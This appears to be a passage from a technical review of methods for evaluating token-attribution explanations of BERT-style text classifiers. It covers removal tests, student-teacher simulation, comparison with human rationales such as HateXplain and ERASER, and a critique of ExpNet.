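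The effect of removing a word can also depend on small details of the wording. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) computed leave-one-out scores before and after perturbing the text and compared the five top-ranked words. The overlap (shared words divided by all the words on either list) averaged 0.62 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa, or just under four shared words out of five. It was 0.85 to 0.89 for decoders with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. The paper attributes the difference to the encoder architecture, but size could be the cause, since these encoders are also far smaller than the decoders. For BERT, the overlap was 0.71 on SST-2 and only 0.49 on IMDb, so removal results for a single long review deserve particular caution.

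### Comparisons since 2020

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares integrated gradients, rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT classifier for SST-2, but it doesn't test the explanations by removing words. Kancharla judged the heat maps by eye and preferred integrated gradients, which highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout often emphasised [CLS], punctuation and function words, and the SHAP scores varied with the set-up. Kancharla defines faithfulness as whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, which is closer to plausibility. Dropping the special tokens from rollout's heat maps would also fix part of its poor result.

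*Contrast-CAT*, from 2025, has the most useful numbers for attention-based methods on BERT. It starts from AttCAT, which multiplies each token's vector by its gradient and its attention, and subtracts the vector $r_i^{(l)}$ found at the same position and layer of a reference text:

$$s_i = \sum_l \hat\alpha_i^{(l)}\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i^{(l)}} \cdot \big(x_i^{(l)} - r_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The reference is a training text with a score below 0.001 for the class. Suppose a token has the vector (−3, 1) and the gradient (1, 2). Without subtracting the reference vector, the product is −3 + 2 = −1, so the token seems to count against the class. If the reference vector is (−3, −1), the difference is (0, 2) and the product is 4. The −3 occurs in both texts, so it isn't specific to this class, and the subtraction removes it. In "It is very slow", AttCAT failed to mark "slow" as evidence for the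 negative label, while Contrast-CAT gave it the highest score.

The method repeats this with 30 references per class. For each resulting map, it removes the top tokens one by one and measures the average fall in probability. It then averages only the maps that score at least one standard deviation above the mean.

The tests used up to 2,000 texts per dataset and removed 10% to 90% of the tokens. The table gives the area under the curve for the fall in probability. This area should be large when the most relevant tokens are removed first and small when the least relevant are removed first.

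| Method | SST-2, most relevant first | SST-2, least relevant first | IMDb, most relevant first | IMDb, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.335 | 0.158 |
| Rollout | 0.329 | 0.373 | 0.339 | 0.126 |
| Attention × gradient, signs kept | 0.109 | 0.681 | 0.075 | 0.709 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.356 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.118 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.432 | 0.215 | 0.458 | 0.061 |
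| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.205 | 0.644 | 0.119 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.147 | 0.738 | 0.047 |

Raw attention carries some information on both datasets, since removing its top-ranked tokens does more damage than removing its bottom-ranked ones. On SST-2, however, removing the tokens that rollout ranks lowest does more damage than removing those it ranks highest. When the tokens ranked most relevant were removed first, raw attention also clearly beat rollout on Amazon and Yelp reviews, so including the extra layers did not help there.

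The row for attention × gradient looks wrong. A useless score would give similar numbers in both directions, but this one's ranking is almost perfectly reversed. Reversing the ranking would swap the two columns, giving 0.681 and 0.109 on SST-2, both better than Contrast-CAT's results. It would also narrowly beat Contrast-CAT in both directions on Amazon reviews. A sign error in the baseline's code would explain this, though a systematic shift in the gradients could also contribute. Until the cause is known, these figures are not evidence against signed attention gradients.

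Contrast-CAT scored 0.433 on SST-2 and 0.634 on IMDb with random references, about the same as AttCAT, and 0.089 and 0.124 with references from the same class, so the choice of references evidently matters a great deal. The filter's contribution is less clear, because the random version appears to replace both the selection of references and the filtering. The filter also gives Contrast-CAT an advantage over the other methods, because it discards maps that do badly on a removal test before the result is scored on another removal test.

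*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compares six explanation methods on TinyBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large, XLM-R large and DeBERTa-xlarge, using IMDb reviews and tweets. It measures agreement with human annotators and three other properties, but does not test faithfulness by removing words. LIME had the best overall score. Attention came first on two of the properties, but both measures make it look better than it is.

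One of these is robustness, which they define as the average change in a word's score after a small change to the text. On IMDb, attention changed by only 0.0020 to 0.0073. But two sets of non-negative scores that each sum to one can differ by at most 2 in total, so the average change for a 250-word review can't exceed 0.008, however different the two heat maps look. If the attention scores do sum to one, the IMDb result is weak evidence of robustness. The tweets are better evidence, because the limit for a 20-word tweet is 0.1 and the measured change was at most 0.0051.

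The other property is consistency. Mersha and colleagues train the same model from two random starts and check whether texts whose attention weights differ greatly also have explanations that differ greatly. When the explanation is the attention itself, this test compares the attention weights with themselves, so the score of 0.9999 was guaranteed. Attention came last in contrastivity, the difference between the explanations for two classes, which is expected because it isn't class-specific. The combined scores are also unreliable. For Grad-CAM on TinyBERT and IMDb, the paper's formula gives 0.18, but its table shows 0.66.

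*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* by Atanasova and colleagues (2020) set the example for such broad comparisons. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) describes it as the first unified comparison across three text classification tasks and three architectures. One of the 2020 study's tests replaced growing shares of the top-ranked tokens and measured the classifier's performance instead of the probability of one class. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* by Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) reports that the study's results depended heavily on the model and the task, and that gradient-based methods generally did best.

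### Whether the sign is right

Most removal tests use only the order of the scores. The faithfulness violation test by Liu and colleagues also uses the sign. It takes the token with the largest score in absolute terms, removes it and records the change in the probability of the predicted class:

$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)$$

A violation occurs when the score and ΔC have opposite signs. Suppose a classifier labels "good service but horrible food" as negative with a probability of 0.90, and attention is highest on "good". Removing "good" raises the probability to 0.97, so ΔC is −0.07. This is a violation because the attention weight is positive.

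Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counts for or against the label. Raw attention therefore fails the test whenever its top word counts against the label. Even if the weights are meant to show only importance, a reader who sees a highlighted word beside a label will usually take it as a reason for that label, and the test measures how often that would be a mistake.

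| Score | Yelp | AGNews | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention largely to its lack of a sign, but their figures suggest that choosing the wrong word matters at least as much. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient leaves every score non-negative, yet it reduces violations on AGNews from 28% to 7%, more than adding the sign does. This is probably because it moves the top score to a word that affects the prediction. Removing a word that hardly matters can change the prediction slightly in either direction, and the test counts even a change of −0.0001 as a full violation.

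The text classifiers in these experiments were recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer. Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images, where attention × gradient had more violations than on the simpler models. Text classifiers with more layers also had more frequent violations. The low violation rates for Yelp and AGNews may therefore be too low for BERT, but they still give further reason to doubt the reversed result for attention × gradient in the Contrast-CAT comparison.

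### Choosing an explanation by its test score

If removal tests measure the quality of an explanation, one could search directly for the ranking with the best score. Zhou and Shah search for the ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They build rankings one word at a time and keep the 100 best partial rankings at each step. In the "simply not good" example, the best of the six possible orders is "not, simply, good", which has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.20, for a score of 0.30.

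On the RoBERTa classifier, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. A ranking could score well because of quirks in the measure, but Zhou and Shah report that the search also did well on average on other removal measures and was competitive in tests with a known answer. They found no strong evidence that it exploited the classifier. The tests with a known answer are more convincing, because the other removal measures share most of the same weaknesses.

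Mylonas and colleagues apply the same idea to attention. For each text, their method tries all 784 combinations of heads, layers and ways of reading the matrix, and keeps the one with the best faithfulness score. They designed that score themselves:

$$\mathrm{RFT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the fall in the label's probability when the "unknown" token replaces token *i*, with the sign reversed if the token's score is negative. The token's rank by the size of its score is $r_i$. A token with a score of zero counts against the explanation if replacing it changes the probability. If replacement works like deletion, the falls for "simply not good" are 0.8 for "not", 0.2 for "good" and 0 for "simply". A ranking of "good, not, simply" with positive scores for the first two words gets (0.2 + 0.8/2)/3 = 0.20. Swapping "good" and "not" raises this to 0.30.

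The table shows the results for BERT. The usual combination averages over heads and layers and takes the [CLS] row. The fixed choice is the single combination that did best on an initial set of texts.

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Usual combination | Fixed choice | Choice per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.180 | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| Film reviews | 0.011 | 0.062 | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.242 |
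| Stroke notes | 0.068 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.292 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.453 | 0.636 |

Choosing the ranking separately for each text gives the best result on every dataset, but it had to do well because the same score was used to choose the ranking and to evaluate it. Even 784 random rankings would include many good ones. For a 20-word text, about 39 of them would put the most influential word first, and about two of those would also put the second most influential word second.

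The fixed choice is a better measure of how much the search reveals about the model, because the same choice has to work across texts. On film reviews, it keeps only 0.005 of the 0.110 gain. On the sentence pairs, it keeps more than half, so some combinations are better for that classifier. Different heads may also suit different texts, but this comparison can't separate that benefit from the effect of selection.

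When a test is used to select explanations, their results on that test are therefore very weak evidence of an improvement, and a different test has to confirm it. When explanations were compared with human rationales, the choice per text no longer ranked ahead of the fixed choice, which had the better average rank (2.4 versus 3.6). Mylonas and colleagues also justify their score by its correlation with human rationales, but agreement with people is a sign that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

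A more basic problem with the search is that computing RFT already requires measuring the effect of replacing each token. Ranking the tokens by the size of those effects, with the matching signs, gives the highest possible RFT, because RFT then divides the largest effect by 1, the next by 2 and so on. The search through attention matrices is therefore a roundabout way to approximate leave-one-out. It takes an average of 132 seconds for a film review, compared with 0.009 seconds for the usual combination.

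Zhou and Shah prove a similar result for two older measures. The first is whether removing the top word changes the label, and the second is the correlation between an explanation's scores and the effects of removing each word alone. Leave-one-out is optimal for both by definition. They also explain why these measures are not enough, which is that removing one word at a time undervalues words that make the same point. For "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", an explanation that gives all three adjectives scores of almost zero would be rated perfect.

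### Why agreement between methods proves little

Some papers don't remove words and instead compare a new method's ranking with that of an established one. Neely and colleagues examined this practice with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input) and two versions of SHAP. They applied these methods to DistilBERT and a recurrent model on five datasets, explaining 500 texts for each of three training runs. They compared the methods with rollout on DistilBERT and with raw attention on the recurrent model.

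On DistilBERT, the Kendall correlation between rollout and the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. This is weak evidence against rollout, because LIME and integrated gradients also correlated with each other at only 0.11 to 0.29. The two versions of SHAP correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18, even though they approximate the same quantity. On the recurrent model, they correlated at 0.70 on IMDb and 0.81 on SST-2.

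The only moderate correlations on DistilBERT were between methods that share a calculation. One version of SHAP builds on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, and each correlated with the method it builds on at about 0.4 to 0.6. This agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because methods that share a calculation are likely to make the same mistakes.

A low correlation can also exaggerate a disagreement. In one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but their average correlation was 0.01 because Kendall's measure also counts the order of the unimportant words. Comparing only the top words reduces this problem, but the methods still disagree. In Pruthi and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the top 10% of tokens chosen by attention had a 15% overlap with LIME's top 10% and a 24% overlap with that of integrated gradients, compared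 with 10% for a random choice.

Neely and colleagues also question whether a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction between sentences, it is unclear which should rank higher. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This is sensible advice for choosing a plausible explanation, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

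### Teaching a second model

Pruthi and colleagues propose a test that does not remove words from the texts. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model and receives explanations of the teacher's predictions during training. It then predicts the teacher's labels on new texts without explanations. If the explanations contain useful information about the teacher, the student should match the teacher's labels more often than a student trained without explanations.

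Withholding explanations at test time prevents the student from reading the label directly from them. For example, an explanation could highlight the start of the text for positive labels and the next few words for negative ones. These highlights would reveal the label without showing how the teacher reached it.

The teacher was BERT-base, fine-tuned on IMDb to 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation was the top 10% of tokens. One way to use the explanations was to train the student's last-layer [CLS] attention to focus on those tokens. The table gives the percentage of new texts on which a BERT-base student trained this way agreed with the teacher, next to removal scores for the same explanations.

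| Explanation | Agreement, 1,000 examples | Agreement, 2,000 examples | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | – | – |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

In the student test, attention helped the students most, while LIME, which ranked first in both removal tests, did not help them. Across all students and training methods, the ranking from the student test had a correlation of only 0.39 with the rankings from the removal tests.

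The removal scores are a reason for caution when comparing papers. In these scores, attention does well and gradient × input is close to random, but in Ali and colleagues' test on IMDb, gradient × input was far ahead of last-layer attention. The two tests differ in how they remove words and in how much of the text they cover. These differences, or differences in the implementations, can evidently reverse a ranking.

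Training the student's attention to match the teacher's gives attention explanations an obvious advantage, so Pruthi and colleagues also trained students to predict which tokens the explanation marked. One of these was a recurrent student with no attention layer. With 4,000 examples, attention explanations raised its agreement from 71.1% to 78.1%, while random explanations raised it to 75.8% and the trick explanations that merely encode the label raised it to 77.4%. Most of the gain must therefore come from the additional training task, not from the information in the explanations. With 8,000 examples, attention had a clearer lead, at 88.3% against 86.4% for random explanations.

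Even a clear gain doesn't establish faithfulness. Because the teacher is usually right, a student can imitate it better by learning which words generally express sentiment. Explanations that highlight these words would help the student even if the teacher had relied on other words. The test would be more informative with a teacher that was often wrong for a known reason.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test with people. Thirty crowdworkers each read 60 reviews, 40 of them with highlighted words, and guessed the model's label on the other 20. The model had misclassified half the reviews, so guessing the true sentiment would not be enough. Workers shown attention explanations were right 69% of the time, those shown LIME explanations 68%, and those shown random highlights 75%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with ten people per group, only a very large difference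 would have been.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) takes the contrast with the automated results as confirmation that a student model is not a substitute for a human reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found a similar gap on question answering between a student-teacher test and one in which a judge scored the explanations. For sentences generated from attribution scores, improvements in the judge's scores did not carry over to the student-teacher test, and correlations between the two tests were weak or negative.

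## Comparing explanations with human rationales

Human rationales are the words that annotators marked as reasons for a label. Comparing an explanation with these rationales avoids the damaged texts that a removal test creates. But it measures only plausibility, because the annotators marked the words without knowing anything about the classifier.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose annotators marked "not" and "good" in "the plot was not good", and an explanation ranks the words in the order "good", "plot", "not", "was", "the".

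Token F1 requires a yes-or-no decision about each word. The usual rule selects the *k* highest-ranked words, where *k* is the average number of words that people marked per text. With *k* = 2, the explanation selects "good" and "plot". Its precision P, the share of selected words that people marked, is 0.5. Its recall R, the share of marked words that it selected, is also 0.5. Token F1 combines the two and is 0.5 as well:

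$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. The example has six such pairs, and the marked word ranks higher in all of them except "not" and "plot", so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A third measure, AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the ranking.

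A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on any text, but its F1 depends on how much people marked. If they marked a share *p* of the words and the explanation selects a random share *q*, precision is about *p* and recall about *q*, so

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If people marked a fraction *p* of the words, selecting the same number of words at random gives an F1 of *p* on average. Selecting every word gives 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is higher. In a dataset where people marked 6% of the words, these scores are 0.06 and 0.11. In a dataset where they marked 46%, the scores are 0.46 and 0.63. An F1 of 0.4 would be excellent on the first dataset and worse than random on the second.

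AUROC is also noisy when people mark few words. If they mark one word out of 31, the AUROC is the share of the other 30 words that rank below it, so a random ranking is about equally likely to give any value between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30. With two marked words, the standard deviation is 0.21.

### What people mark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets with human rationales, including the film reviews on which Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method did well. The original annotators of those reviews marked 7% to 9% of the text. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the supporting evidence in 50 of the reviews, and these annotators marked 19%. An explanation therefore loses precision when it highlights good evidence that the original annotators skipped. People also disagree with each other about what to mark, so an F1 of 1.0 is not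 a realistic target. On the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement, one person's marks had an average F1 of 0.62 to 0.87 against the reference marks.

They also scored several explanation methods on a classifier that adds a recurrent layer and an attention layer to BERT. The table compares attention in the added layer with LIME on plausibility (AUPRC) and comprehensiveness.

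| Dataset | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, LIME | AUPRC, random | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 |

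On film reviews, attention agrees with the annotators much better than LIME does, but removing LIME's top words damages the prediction more. The more plausible method is therefore the less faithful one, at least by this measure. The random column shows that attention's 0.606 on the commonsense questions, which looks like its best result, is barely above chance.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the most popular of the newer datasets. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab that crowdworkers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three workers also marked the words that could justify the label. They marked about 5.5 words on average, while posts across the whole dataset average 23.4 words. Some of these workers had not labelled the post themselves, so their marks justify someone else's decision.

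The words annotators mark are also fairly predictable. The three most frequent content words in the rationales for offensive posts occur in 47% of those posts. A fixed list of slurs would match many rationales without using a classifier.

The share of a text that human rationales cover depends on how researchers obtain them. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) derive rationales for film-review sentences from existing sentiment labels for phrases, and these rationales cover 46% of the tokens. *Learning to Explain* reports an average of three marked words per sentence for SST-2, which comes from the same collection and has sentences of about 19 words. F1 scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though both papers use film reviews.

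### Classifiers of biased news

Chen and colleagues' study of biased news shows how hard the task becomes when rationales are very short. It uses BABE, a dataset of 3,700 sentences introduced in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022). Trained experts labelled each sentence and marked any biased words. Chen and colleagues kept 2,762 sentences, half of them biased. The experts marked an average of 1.72 tokens per biased sentence, or about 6% of the text.

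They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes, first in the ordinary way and then with a second loss that pushes attention toward the marked words:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{label loss} + \lambda \cdot \underset{t}{\mathrm{mean}}\; (r_t - \alpha_t)^2$$

The mean is over the tokens *t* of the sentence. $r_t$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other, and $\alpha_t$ is the last-layer attention from [CLS], rescaled so that the smallest weight in the sentence is 0 and the largest is 1. In the table, the number before each arrow comes from ordinary training and the number after it from training with the attention loss. Macro F1 measures classification performance, and the other columns give the AUROC of each explanation.

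| Model | Macro F1 | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.829 → 0.805 | 0.523 → 0.476 | 0.497 → 0.506 | 0.583 → 0.566 |
| BERT-large | 0.812 → 0.809 | 0.554 → 0.487 | 0.515 → 0.496 | 0.621 → 0.535 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.843 → 0.831 | 0.492 → 0.575 | 0.426 → 0.465 | 0.687 → 0.674 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.849 → 0.863 | 0.470 → 0.512 | 0.484 → 0.522 | 0.620 → 0.661 |

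With ordinary training, only gradient-weighted attention is clearly better than chance on all four models. Raw attention stays close to the chance level of 0.5. Rollout scores below 0.5 on RoBERTa-base, so it tends to rank the words the experts marked below the other words, though the rollout scores may have been computed with the reversed product printed in the paper.

The standard deviations are large, from 0.16 to 0.32. Chen and colleagues interpret this as substantial variation between examples, but even random rankings would produce a spread of 0.2 to 0.3 when only one or two words per sentence are marked. Most of the spread may therefore be unrelated to the explanations. The test set has about 207 biased sentences, so each average is uncertain by roughly 0.02.

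The attention loss raised the AUROC in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six. Chen and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 from eight values using BERT-base on the validation set, where this setting raised the AUROC of gradient-weighted attention from 0.623 to 0.658. On the test set, it lowered the same model's AUROC from 0.583 to 0.566. The differences are small and few words were marked, so the validation gain may have been due to chance.

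Last-layer attention itself became less plausible in both BERT models, which is odd because the loss trains that attention. One possible reason is that when a sentence's largest weight is on [SEP], as it often is in BERT, rescaling sets [SEP] to 1 and may leave every word close to 0. The loss for an average biased sentence is then only about (1 + 1.72)/31, or 0.09, so moving attention to the marked words would reduce it very little. A larger λ would give this loss more weight, but at λ = 5 both the AUROC and the classification got worse.

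### Plausibility and the heads that carry the prediction

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the models with plausible explanations were the ones whose predictions depended on a few attention heads. They replaced the marked words with mask tokens and ran the model on the masked sentences, restoring one head's output at a time from the original sentence. They ranked the heads by how much restoring each one changed the predicted probability of bias. They then restored the top heads together and measured retention, which is the gap in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences as a share of the same gap in the intact model.

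With ordinary training and 30 heads restored, retention was 57% for BERT-base, 92% for BERT-large, 29% for RoBERTa-base and 7% for RoBERTa-large. The attention loss left retention unchanged for BERT-base, raised it to 49% for RoBERTa-base, and lowered it to 41% for BERT-large and 3% for RoBERTa-large. Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between retention and plausibility. The rank correlation between retention and each model's best AUROC is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight trained models.

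I would not rely much on the retention figures. Chen and colleagues computed the probabilities with a separate linear classifier trained on the [CLS] vectors, and for BERT-large the intact gap was only 0.016. A retention of 92% is therefore 92% of a very small gap, although the fine-tuned classifier itself separates the two classes well. Retention also describes how concentrated a computation is. If a model spread its computation over a hundred heads, retention would be low even if the heat map were perfectly faithful. The result is a reason not to infer one property from the other, but it doesn't show that the plausible heat maps were unfaithful.

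### Training attention to match the marks

Mathew and colleagues had tried the same kind of training in 2020, with a much heavier weight. They averaged the annotators' marks into a target distribution for each post, then added the cross-entropy between that target and the model's attention, multiplied by 100, to the training loss. For a recurrent classifier, this raised token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506 and AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841. For BERT, token F1 fell from 0.497 to 0.411 and AUPRC from 0.778 to 0.626, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.690 to 0.698. Mathew and colleagues don't explain why the results differed so much between the two models, but part of the reason may be that they chose the weight for its effect on classification.

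Attention in BERT can certainly learn the marks. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a single head in one of BERT's middle layers on HateXplain. They applied the attention loss only to hateful and offensive posts, with a weight of 10. The token F1 of that head's [CLS] row rose from 0.122 to 0.648, and macro F1 for classification barely moved, from 0.671 to 0.683. (Mathew and colleagues' BERT scored 0.497 without any attention training, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which weights one reads beforehand.)

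The choice of head made almost no difference. Eilertsen and colleagues trained each of the layer's twelve heads in turn, and all reached a token F1 between 0.648 and 0.657. Training the average over heads in any of six layers gave 0.639 to 0.650. They present this as robustness, but it also raises doubt about what the highlights explain. If any head can learn to attend to the marked words while the classifier performs as before, this attention may be a side task that has little effect on the later layers.

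Removal scores can be used to check whether the trained head's highlights were also more faithful to the model. Their comprehensiveness was 0.417, compared with 0.447 for the attention of Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT, so although they agreed far better with people, removing them affected the prediction slightly less. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, which means the highlighted words alone supported the prediction well. The models were trained separately, so small differences between their scores mean little, but a large gain in faithfulness should have improved both measures.

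One published example is a post that compares refugees to rabid animals. After training, the model's attention falls on the words that the annotators marked. The annotators labelled the post as hate speech, but the model still classifies it as merely offensive, with a probability of 60% instead of 90%. A moderator who saw only the heat map could not tell that the model's label differed from the annotators' label.

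Training on rationales doesn't reliably make classifiers better either. Kamp and colleagues added a similar attention loss to four models on 14 versions of six tasks. Average performance improved on six of the 14 for BERT and eight for ModernBERT. The clearest gain was for BERT on detecting arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%. They suggest that where the loss didn't help, the model may already have used words similar to those the annotators marked, or training on the marked words may have made it rely less on shortcuts that had raised its score. On HateXplain, training on words marked by at least one annotator generally worked better than training only on words marked by all of them.

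### Learning the marks from attention weights

ExpNet, the method in *Learning to Explain*, trains a separate 417-parameter network to predict which tokens people mark, without changing the classifier. For each token, the network takes as input the 24 last-layer attention weights between that token and [CLS], in both directions. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a probability that people would mark the token, and ExpNet selects every token with a probability above 0.5.

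The tests are demanding because ExpNet trains on two of three tasks and then explains classifiers for the third. The tasks are HateXplain, SST-2 and CoLA (deciding whether a sentence is grammatical). In the training data, only the rationales for HateXplain came from people, while those for SST-2 and CoLA came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model. The table gives token F1 for ExpNet, two reduced versions of it and some of the twelve existing methods in the comparison.

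| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| GradCAM | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, only attention from [CLS] | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
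| ExpNet, only attention to [CLS] | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

ExpNet beats every existing method on every task. But on CoLA, so does random selection, which should make anyone suspicious of that column.

The cause is the rule for choosing *k*. On CoLA, the existing methods had to select 15 words per sentence, and raw attention reached a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.214 by selecting practically every word. If people marked 21.4% of the words, selecting every word gives an F1 of 2 × 0.214/1.214 = 0.353, which is the score in the table. The other methods score about the same because they also selected nearly every word, so how they ranked the words hardly mattered.

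The random score can't be right either. A random selection should have a precision equal to the share of marked words, about 0.21, but the paper's figures imply 0.388. With the correct precision, its F1 would be about 0.28. The value of *k* is also puzzling. If 15 words cover nearly the whole sentence and people marked a fifth of them, they marked about three words on average. Either Claude marked several times as many words in the training texts as people did in the test texts, or the 15 is a mistake.

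ExpNet was exempt from this rule and could select any number of words. It selected about 43% of each CoLA sentence, so its lead there is mainly over marking every word. On HateXplain, raw attention's precision was twice its recall, so it selected only half as many words as people marked, while ExpNet selected about the right number. AUROC removes this advantage, and by that measure some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on both CoLA and HateXplain. ExpNet came first on both measures only on SST-2.

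Rollout's 0.133 on SST-2 is about half the random score, so rollout must systematically score words that people don't mark above words that they do. This fits Kancharla's observation that rollout's heat maps emphasise punctuation and function words. If the code also ranked [CLS] and [SEP] alongside the words, they could have filled two of the three places, since rollout gives [CLS] a large score by construction.

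The test rationales are also in doubt. According to the main text, two people annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they verified Claude's marks on 195 and 51 of the test sentences. People who check suggestions tend to accept them. Claude also marked 23% of ExpNet's training texts for the SST-2 test and 43% for the CoLA test, so part of ExpNet's success on these two tasks may be agreement with Claude. If the annotators did start from Claude's marks, their agreement of 0.84 on SST-2 is also less impressive. The paper's figure of 0.46 for HateXplain appears to measure agreement on labels, not on words.

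### The model or the annotators

The reduced versions in the table strongly suggest that a network trained to predict human marks from attention weights is learning what annotators mark, not explaining the classifier. On HateXplain, the best version uses only the last-layer attention from each token to [CLS]. *Learning to Explain* interprets this result as offensive words directly influencing the classification, but the architecture rules that out because these weights can't affect the label, apart from the weight of [CLS] on itself. The weights help predict the marks because they correlate with the kind of word that people mark.

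Swapping the two rows of the matrix that turns the [CLS] vector into logits would make the classifier give every text the opposite label, but it wouldn't change any attention weights or ExpNet's map. Because the map would be the same for either label, it can't be a reason for the one the classifier gives.

The training procedure also introduces a bias. ExpNet learns only from texts that the classifier labelled correctly, and its targets are always words that a person (or Claude) found reasonable. For the classifier that relies on the name of a website, no annotator would mark the name, so the training pushes ExpNet toward the sentiment words instead. The heat map would then look reasonable and hide a flaw that the developer needs to find.

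However, ExpNet isn't independent of the classifier. The same 417 parameters work across tasks, so the last-layer attention patterns for words that people mark must be somewhat similar across differently fine-tuned models. This shows that the attention weights contain information about which words people mark, but not that the classifier uses it. A useful control would be to give ExpNet the attention weights of BERT before fine-tuning. If it predicted the marks equally well, its explanations would not depend on anything the classifier learned in fine-tuning.

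*Learning to Explain* still argues for judging explanations by plausibility. It repeats the usual objection that removal tests damage the text, and adds that the network can compensate for a missing word through other paths and that the tests risk being circular without a known right answer. For high-stakes uses, where people have to understand the explanation, it considers agreement with human rationales the more principled standard. It also concedes that ExpNet's maps are "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" and should not count as ground truth.

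The criticisms of removal tests are fair, but agreement with annotators is not a substitute, because even a flawed removal test measures something about what the classifier used. High stakes seem to make that measurement more important, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge.

Predicted rationales can help a content moderator with a long queue, who may only want to find the offending words quickly, whether or not the classifier relied on them. ExpNet can supply these words for about 14 texts per second, while LIME takes eight seconds per text. For this use, a model trained directly to mark words, with no access to the classifier, would also be a fair competitor, but the comparison doesn't include one.
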